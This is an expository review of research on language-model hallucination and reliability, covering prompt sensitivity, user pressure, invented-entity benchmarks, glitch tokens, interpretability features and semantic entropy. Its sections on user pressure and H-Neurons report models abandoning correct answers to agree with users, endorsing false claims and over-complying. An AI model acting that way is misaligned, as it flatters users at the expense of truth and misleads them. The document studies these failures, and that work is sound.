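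Newer models look much less sensitive to prompt wording, partly because older tests exaggerated the problem. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong if they are in an unexpected form. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, results varied far less between templates.

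A model that scores consistently on plain questions may not do so when the wording is misleading. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, compared 12 independently written ways of contradicting a model's correct answer and found that the models' acceptance of the false answer depended substantially on which one they used. The arrangement of the pressure across the conversation also mattered. In one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, false answers were 27.3 percentage points more common when the researchers spread the same pressure over several turns than when they put it all into one late turn.

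Ideally, a model's answer should not depend on the language of the question. A report by UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models on climate science in 13 languages. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was therefore nearly twice that in English. Unlike the effect of changing punctuation, this gap probably reflects the coverage of the training data, since the web has far less text in Swahili than in English.

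### Pressure from the user

The UNESCO researchers also challenged 15 models on questions that each had answered correctly, starting with a simple objection and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and some endorsed claims such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

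About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement. That is a share of the changes, not of all answers, though the lead author's remarks to UN News could be read the other way. Together, the two figures imply a drop of very roughly 25 to 28 points after a first objection, with the claimed expertise and fabricated evidence adding only a few more. A bare "I don't think that is right" gives the model no new information about the climate, so its large effect suggests that the models respond to the disagreement itself. Training on human ratings is a likely cause, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

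Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations containing repeated false statements. According to the university's *Study* (2026), GPT-3.5 reaffirmed the misinformation most often and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within one conversation. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which fits the idea that a false remark has most effect where the model's knowledge is weak. The university takes this as a sign that models resist misinformation better on topics with more training data, but the researchers didn't vary the training data, so obscure topics may be harder for other reasons.

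A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are often right. Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when they had a second chance. A useful test needs both false and genuine corrections, because a model that never changes its answer could still score high on resistance alone.

Dutta and colleagues studied what small models do after they have given in to a false answer. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They argued for one false answer for up to four turns, stopped as soon as the model accepted it, and then asked the question again. The table gives the results for four of their eight models.

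| Model | Accepted the false answer | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B accepted the falsehood about equally often, but R1-Distill-Qwen returned to the right answer every time and Llama hardly ever did. Llama usually gave the right answer again in a new conversation, so the falsehood had not erased the fact from the model. In the capital game, by contrast, false training data changed the parameters, and later correction didn't always repair them.

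The comparison between old and new conversations isn't quite fair, because the final question was worded differently. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated it for 46 of Llama's failures with an identical final question. Llama answered 16 correctly with the full conversation in the prompt, and 42 when they cut the conversation down to the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. When they deleted only the pressure and kept Llama's original correct answer, it got 23 right, which is surprisingly low. The final question included an instruction to disregard earlier claims, so Llama may have disregarded its own correct answer too.

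"Start a new chat" is thus good advice for users of this model, but it may not help with others. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Six larger models, which the researchers accessed through online services, accepted 87 falsehoods in total. The models then answered correctly 79 times in the old conversation and 75 times in a new one.

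### When members of the public write the prompts

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the prompts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people write them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they normally would.

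| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The models' lack of medical knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle to naming a condition, though their advice on what to do was mediocre even when they were tested alone.

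Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. A person with a headache may not realise that its sudden onset is the important detail. The models could have asked for the missing information, but often didn't ask enough.

More of the drop seems to have come from what users did with the replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but barely a third of users' final answers included one. Roughly 25 percentage points were lost between the full description and the chatbot's replies, and another 35 or so between those replies and the users' answers.

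The two losses don't correspond exactly to omission and misunderstanding. The first includes mistakes by the models, which could give very different advice in response to similar messages. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in much the same way, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second loss didn't always come from users misreading a clear reply, because only about a third of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant, and users had to pick the right one from a list that was mostly wrong. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a model's exam score can't replace a test with real users.

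### Does better prompting cure hallucination?

Better prompts reduce hallucination, sometimes by a lot. The warning in the clinical study cut GPT-4o's errors by more than half, though the model still elaborated on nearly a quarter of the invented details. Averaged over the six models, the warning cut errors by only a third.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by the prompt from errors caused by the model. Their "prompt sensitivity" is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate with each style of prompt, *H*ᵢ, and its mean rate over all *n* styles, *H̄*:

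PS = (1/*n*) × Σ |*H*ᵢ − *H̄*|

The median sensitivity for the models tested was 0.079, so changing the prompt style typically moved a model's hallucination rate about eight percentage points from its average. Structured prompts, such as requests for step-by-step reasoning, helped most where sensitivity was high, while other errors persisted regardless of style.

The measure helps in deciding whether a prompt is worth rewriting, but it doesn't identify causes as well as its inventors suggest. They call sensitivity high when it exceeds the median, so about half of the models are "high" by definition. A model that hallucinates in 60% of cases with every prompt scores zero, which could mean that prompts don't matter or that nobody has tried the right one.

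Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who built AbstentionBench, found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at abstaining when a question has no answer. A model that works harder towards an answer will solve more of the solvable problems, but it may also produce an answer when it should have stopped. GPT-5's results with deleted charts show that developers can train a reasoning model to stop in at least some of these situations.

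The larger limit is that writing a better prompt often requires knowledge the writer lacks. A doctor who knew that a test didn't exist wouldn't have mentioned it, and a patient who knew which symptom mattered would need the chatbot less. A general instruction to watch for errors or to abstain when unsure doesn't require that knowledge, and it takes so little effort to add that it is worth including in almost every prompt, but it can't supply a missing fact.

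## Experiments with unfamiliar subjects, symbols and tasks

A prompt can be complete, clear and true but still unlike what was common in the training data. Its subject may be obscure, it may contain a token that rarely appeared in training, or its task may require something other than the usual response to familiar words.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies unfamiliar input for vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. It distinguishes two ways input can differ from training data. In a semantic shift, the category is new. In a covariate shift, the category is known but looks different. In text, a newly approved medicine would be a semantic shift, and a common medicine in a badly scanned prescription would be a covariate shift.

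Lin and colleagues' test contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common kinds of object that are either incidental to the picture or in an unusual form. Ten models did noticeably worse on these questions than on questions about typical pictures, so input can be unfamiliar even if everything in it has a familiar name. The researchers didn't have access to most models' training data, so they looked for objects that other image-and-text models matched only weakly to their names, and people checked the results. This method selects pictures partly because models find them hard, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

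Lin and colleagues also point out that unfamiliar input can trigger hallucinations but doesn't cause all of them. Their evidence is about pictures, but the distinction holds for text too. In the UNESCO study, models gave false answers to climate questions they had just answered correctly, so the subject can't have been too unfamiliar for them. A model can also receive unfamiliar input without hallucinating, as when it answers a question about an invented disease with "I know of no such disease."

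### Things that don't exist

The surest way to ask about something a model has never been trained on is to invent it. Bang and colleagues used invented names such as "Penapis lusitanica", supposedly an animal, and counted any information a model gave about them as a hallucination. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is much larger, with 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented names of events, places and creative works. Jung and Gonen made each term by replacing part of a real one, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and each name by attaching a rarer word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded any invention that appeared in them.

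Some of the questions ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does. Another model judged whether each response abstained. The hallucination rate, shown here for about 1,000 invented terms, is the share of all responses that did not abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
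| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely confirmed that an invented term existed, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained four in ten of them. The form of the question matters because "What does it mean?" wrongly implies that the term has a meaning. These versions of Gemini Flash also show no sign of progress. Each did worse than the one before when asked what invented terms meant, and the newest did about as well as the oldest when asked about the meaning of invented names.

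The hallucination rates for meaning may be somewhat too high. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", includes the name of a real drug, and a doctor could reasonably take it to mean skin inflammation caused by that drug. The judge counted openly labelled guesses as abstentions, which reduces the problem, but a sensible reading that wasn't labelled as a guess would still count as a hallucination.

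Jung and Gonen compared the invented terms and names with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the documents, and common real ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented items correlated strongly with abstention on rare ones (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). This fits the evidence that models do worse on facts that appear rarely in training. But the abstention rates for invented and rare items may still differ, even though they tend to rise and fall together.

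A high abstention rate isn't always good. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B hallucinated least on the full set of inventions, but they also abstained relatively often on common concepts. Of 64 abstaining responses that Jung and Gonen inspected, 11 also included a false claim about something related. For example, Mistral 7B answered a question about an invented "Delta Air train crash" with a caveat that the crash wasn't widely known, followed by a description of a fictitious collision at Los Angeles airport.

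In products that search the web before answering, an empty result often leads the model to decline to answer. This helps less with real but obscure subjects, because a search may return a few loosely related pages.

Invented names can also appear in requests for code. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) is a set of 270 handwritten programming prompts, some of which ask for packages or language features that don't exist. A response passes if, for instance, it points out that a Rust package is fictional and uses a real one instead. This standard is better than only requiring a refusal, because the programmer still gets working code.

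### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

Developers set a tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model, and they may build it from a different sample of text than the training data. A string common in that sample gets its own token, even if filters later remove nearly all the text containing it from the training data. The model receives each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts mainly when the token occurs. If the token almost never occurs, the model doesn't learn to interpret its embedding. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this as the cause of "glitch tokens", which produce erratic output.

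The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described it in 2023. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues examined 182,517 tokens across seven models. All of those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it output a Malayalam word meaning "people". The two meanings are close, so the model may have learned roughly what the token means without learning to reproduce it. Finke found such tokens through GPT-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model that uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5. About 936 of its tokens had very small embeddings, which suggests that they never occurred in training. But many odd strings, including Chinese spam phrases, had unusually large embeddings,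 and GPT-5 could translate some of these but not others.

In the broadest recent test, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten downloadable models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens. Counting characters is hard for language models anyway, so failure to repeat the token is a better measure, and this happened with about 7–10% of tokens by the paper's counts. These percentages are shares of the vocabulary, not of ordinary text, where most of these tokens seldom appear.

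Some glitch tokens are by-products of how tokenizers build words. One tokenizer forms "Infrastructure" by joining smaller pieces, including "rastructure". Since the whole word has its own token, "rastructure" probably hardly ever appears alone in training, but it stays in the vocabulary.

Tang and colleagues also provide good evidence that the token itself causes many of these errors. They replaced each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks. Average accuracy across five models rose from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about things whose names contained glitch tokens. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, but correctly described it as an icon library when the name had a space in it. The model had stored the relevant information but didn't retrieve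 it when given the unfamiliar token.

Not every strange output comes from a glitch token. Tang and colleagues cite the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) as evidence of glitch tokens in Claude Opus 5. According to the post, the words "see the below", followed by a dash and nothing else, made the model invent the missing text. One commenter reproduced this about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts. The words are ordinary, so this looks like the response to a missing attachment described earlier, not the effect of a glitch token.

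### The car-wash question

A task can be unfamiliar even when all its subjects and words are familiar. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They report that many models recommend walking. Walking would be right for nearly any other errand over that distance, but the car has to be at the car wash.

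In their theory, a prompt contains cues, and each cue suggests a way of answering. Here "50 metres" suggests choosing transport by distance, and "car wash" suggests working out what a car wash requires. Call the cue and its way of answering a path. Let *s* be the shortcut answer ("walk"), *a* the answer that the prompt supports ("drive") and *x* the prompt. Then, approximately,

P(*s* | *x*) / P(*a* | *x*) ≥ [π(shortcut path) / π(supported path)] × [P(*s* | *x*, shortcut path) / P(*a* | *x*, supported path)]

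Here π is how common a path is in the pretraining data, which is the cue's frequency multiplied by how often that way of answering appears with the cue. The last fraction compares how reliably each path leads to its own answer. Suppose training text connects short distances with walking 20 times as often as it connects car washes with bringing a car, and each path leads to its own answer 90% of the time. Then "walk" is 20 times as probable as "drive".

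This result depends on a strong assumption, that nothing in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two paths. Suppose that the words "car wash" made the supported path 30 times as plausible relative to the shortcut. "Drive" would then be more probable, by three to two. Hu and colleagues accept that this can happen. They expect the assumption to hold when the two cues rarely occur together in training, so that the model has had little chance to learn which of them matters. They also sketch a version in which the prompt has some influence, and a sufficiently common shortcut still wins. (The proof also treats another factor as negligible. It doesn't depend on the prompt, but it needn't be close to one.)

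### Ignorance or failure to use knowledge

Hu and colleagues tested the theory with TrapQA, which has two sets of questions. One set tests whether models can tell similar scientists apart. To build it, the researchers started with 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and kept the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. For example, models have to decide whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

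In new conversations, the researchers asked about the deciding fact, which is whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. If a model gets both answers right but still picks Einstein, it seems to have failed to use information it can recall. The table covers 2,925 questions, asked with web search disabled.

| Model and reasoning | Error rate | Errors with both fact checks right | Errors with one right | Errors with neither right | Error rate with profiles in the prompt |
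|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 424 | 266 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 66 | 107 | 9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 600 | 468 | 21 | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 140 | 152 | 17 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 57 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 74 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 198 | 134 | 12 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 159 | 133 | 8 | 0% |

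Complete ignorance of the deciding facts explains very few errors. In six of the eight settings, most errors occurred despite correct answers to both fact checks, and Hu and colleagues conclude that many errors are failures to use knowledge.

That conclusion is probably right for some errors, but the evidence for it is weaker than the checks suggest, because each check is a yes-or-no question whose answer a model can guess. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will pass both checks about half the time and fail one about half the time. The number of errors with exactly one check right is therefore a rough ceiling on how many passed both by luck. Luck could explain about 16 of the 57 errors for Gemini with low reasoning, and all 66 for Claude with high reasoning. Asking each fact check several times, in different wordings, would be a better test.

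Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt removed almost every error, so the models could compare two people when given the facts. This doesn't show whether the models lacked the facts or failed to recall them, since the profiles would help in either case. Still, the pattern resembles the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found.

### Testing the theory's assumptions

Taken literally, the formula predicts a wrong answer whenever the shortcut is more common than the supported path and leads to its answer at least as reliably. But even DeepSeek without reasoning got 63% of the scientist questions right. Either the shortcut was more common in only a minority of questions, or the prompt usually outweighed it. We can't tell which, because Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data and didn't measure how common either path was. They acknowledge this and present their results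 as evidence about behaviour, not about what happens inside the models.

Hu and colleagues did test a simpler idea, that models pick the more famous scientist. They measured fame by the length, views and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. They conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, for example between a person and a university or an award. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can nearly always suggest some association after seeing the error.

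The other set contains 500 everyday questions in the style of the car-wash one. In one, a mechanic wants to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, and the question is whether to drive the mower over or walk there without it. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. The prompt contains the information that decides the answer, so these errors are better evidence than those on the scientist questions that a model can fail to use information it has.

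Some of the official answers are debatable. One question asks how to tell a projection operator, in the middle of a live show, where a spare cable is. The official answer is to use the show's chat, though walking over and telling the operator quietly might be fine. Of the 500 questions, 211 were missed by at least one of the four models, and some of those misses may be due to flaws in the questions. The spread from 3.6% to 36.4% also shows that such shortcuts mislead some models more than others.

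### Altered puzzles and restricted training

Earlier studies changed familiar tasks to see whether models had learned a method or memorized answers. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 add numbers in base 9, and it did much worse than in the usual base 10. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who wrote the problem about undersized kiwis, also tested models in 2024 on school mathematics problems in which only the numbers had been changed. The models became less accurate, although the method for solving the problems stayed the same.

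In a 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues examined whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is a "mirage". To control the training data completely, they trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters according to rules. The models did well on the kinds of problem they had trained on and badly when the rules, the length or the format changed, sometimes writing sensible steps that ended in a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new kind of problem largely fixed these failures.

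The experiment is good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a general method. Critics reasonably replied that it provides little evidence about large models. A small model trained on only a few letter puzzles didn't need to learn anything broader, while a large one has trained on thousands of kinds of problem and may have learned methods that work on new ones. Only testing large models on new tasks can show whether they have learned such methods.

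### New tasks that models solve

ARC-AGI-3 is such a test. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The organisation behind it tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. Models initially did very badly, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

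GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% later in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with maximum reasoning, it also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. (The comparison is with the median among people who completed the level.)

The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The games were equally unfamiliar, so the 37-point difference came from how the model kept track of its work. A researcher who saw only the lower score might have attributed it to the novelty of the games.

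The scored games aren't public, but they may not be entirely unfamiliar to a model, because a developer could train it on public games from the same series or on similar ones. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Still, a model that had only memorised solutions would fail games it had never played.

Mathematics provides an even clearer case, because nobody can train a model on a proof that doesn't exist yet. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model then helped prove a bound of 186. The training data presumably included earlier work on the problem, but not this result.

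Whether the answer can be worked out matters more than whether it was in the training data, so language models don't always fail on unfamiliar input. A game gives the player information after every move, and a mathematician or a program can check each step of a proof. An obscure person's birthday can't be worked out in this way, so a model has to have stored it or look it up. Das and Srivastava's theory makes a similar distinction. The car-wash question can be worked out, and more reasoning often helps with questions of that kind. It cut Claude's errors on the scientist questions from 23.9% to 6.2%, although it made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse.

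Researchers have to define what is unfamiliar before they see the answers, as Jung and Gonen did by searching billions of documents and Zhao and colleagues did by controlling the training. Otherwise, a defender of the general claim could count every success as familiar, and no experiment could prove the claim wrong. They might argue, for example, that games and proofs are in the training data in a broad sense because they are made of familiar parts.

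Success on new puzzles is also a poor guide to whether a model will abstain when it lacks a fact. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every ARC game but still hallucinates. OpenAI reports that it scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

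## Signals of uncertainty inside the model and across repeated answers

An invented answer can be as fluent as a correct one, so readers often can't tell them apart. Researchers have looked for signs of guessing in the model's internal activity and in how much its answers vary when they ask the same question several times. If either reliably separates guesses from recalled facts, a system could decline to answer instead of guessing.

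### What a feature is

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The layers contain neurons, units that become more or less active depending on the text. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, apparently because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity, called features, that each correspond to one concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the list of numbers by adding together a few patterns from a large collection.

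To label a feature, researchers read the texts in which it is most active. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one feature that responds to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another that responds to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". They called these the known-entity and unknown-entity features.

A label like this is only a hypothesis, so researchers test it by changing the feature's strength and running the model again. If *x* is the model's internal state and *d* is the feature's pattern, they replace *x* with *x* + α*d*, where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed features related to Texas and strengthened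 ones related to California, and the model output "Sacramento" instead.

### A default "can't answer" pathway

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic then asked the model about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. Given only the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

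In the chat format, "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess, instead of declining to answer. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Underspecified" in place of a sport. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of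 the mechanism.

They also studied an error the model made without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image recognition paper he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any suppression, it declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

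So these features may respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the particular fact. That could help explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. A model may have seen an author's name far more often than a list of the author's papers. If so, half-familiar subjects would also be riskier than unknown ones. But this is one example from one model, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

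### Whether the model uses the features

Ferrando and colleagues worked with smaller models that anyone can download, mainly the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

Strongly activating the unknown-entity feature made the two-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Editing its weights so that no layer could write to this feature made it decline much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the pretrained model but also affected the chat version, which suggests that post-training builds on a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

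Another feature, in an earlier Gemma model, helped predict wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." Its AUROC was 73.2%, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the main experiment and confirmed that activating the unknown-entity feature strongly increases abstention, which rose from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value that still occurs in normal use raised abstention by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Pushing it beyond its normal range at the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

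A very strong intervention on the feature may affect parts of the network that the feature never affects in normal use. The original experiment therefore shows only that the feature can control abstention, not that the model relies on it.

Che and Li found similar evidence when they tested the known-entity feature in Gemma. The model's accuracy on questions about a subject was 11.2 points higher when the prompt used the subject's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state at the name from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none. The internal state at the name therefore contained the information that improved the answers, but the known-entity feature didn't carry it.

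They also tested a broader pattern, the average difference in activity between known and unknown subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known subjects the values of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention, but doing the reverse removed only 7%. The pattern is nearly enough to cause abstention, but the model seems to have other ways of producing it. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%, so the mechanism may differ between models.

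Other follow-ups from 2026 had mixed results. Che and Li cite work by Galeone and colleagues in which the pattern that detected invented subjects differed from the one that controlled refusal. In Vicentino's study of a Qwen model, adjusting a single feature didn't improve calibration, and disabling several features increased hallucination. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports features for the language of refusal, such as hedges and apologies, but none that marks a made-up answer. This fits the idea that hallucination happens when something wrongly switches off the "can't answer" pathway, but the set of features may also have missed such a marker.

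### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They sampled several answers to each of a set of trivia questions, labelled the answers right or wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the answer itself. They then trained a simple classifier with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. They named the neurons that still had positive weights H-Neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

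The table shows how often the classifier was right for four of the six models. The figure in brackets is the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
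| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from zero to three. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. This would connect hallucination with the results on pressure from users, where simply objecting to a correct answer was often enough to change it. However, some results rose and fell irregularly, and Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model outside its normal range. Che and Li found the same weakness in the work on entity features.

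Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked, with an AUROC for Gemma of 81.1% on trivia and 97.4% on biomedical questions, though only 62.8% on questions from web searches. They trained the detector on clear cases, in which all ten sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong, so it may do worse on questions a model sometimes gets right.

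The evidence that these neurons cause hallucination is much weaker. Suppressing them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. If the neurons mainly produced errors, accuracy should have risen, or at least not fallen. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop could come from extra refusals. But suppressing random neurons in the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of its drop may have nothing to do with the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues stress that the effects are statistically significant, but that doesn't make them useful for reducing hallucination.

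The particular neurons also matter less than the name "H-Neurons" suggests. The method selected 22 neurons in Gemma across the three sets of questions. None were selected for all three sets, and 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method left out. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, and the method picks a few that happen to represent it well.

### Asking the same question ten times

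Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. A model that has stored a fact should give much the same answer each time, while one that is guessing may give several different answers. The difficulty is that the same answer can have many wordings. The 2024 *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* deals with this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
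2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the simplest version is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a system prompts a model ten times with the question "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" The answers "Jon Fosse" and "It went to the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse" belong to the same group.

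| Sizes of the groups | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| ten groups of 1 | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

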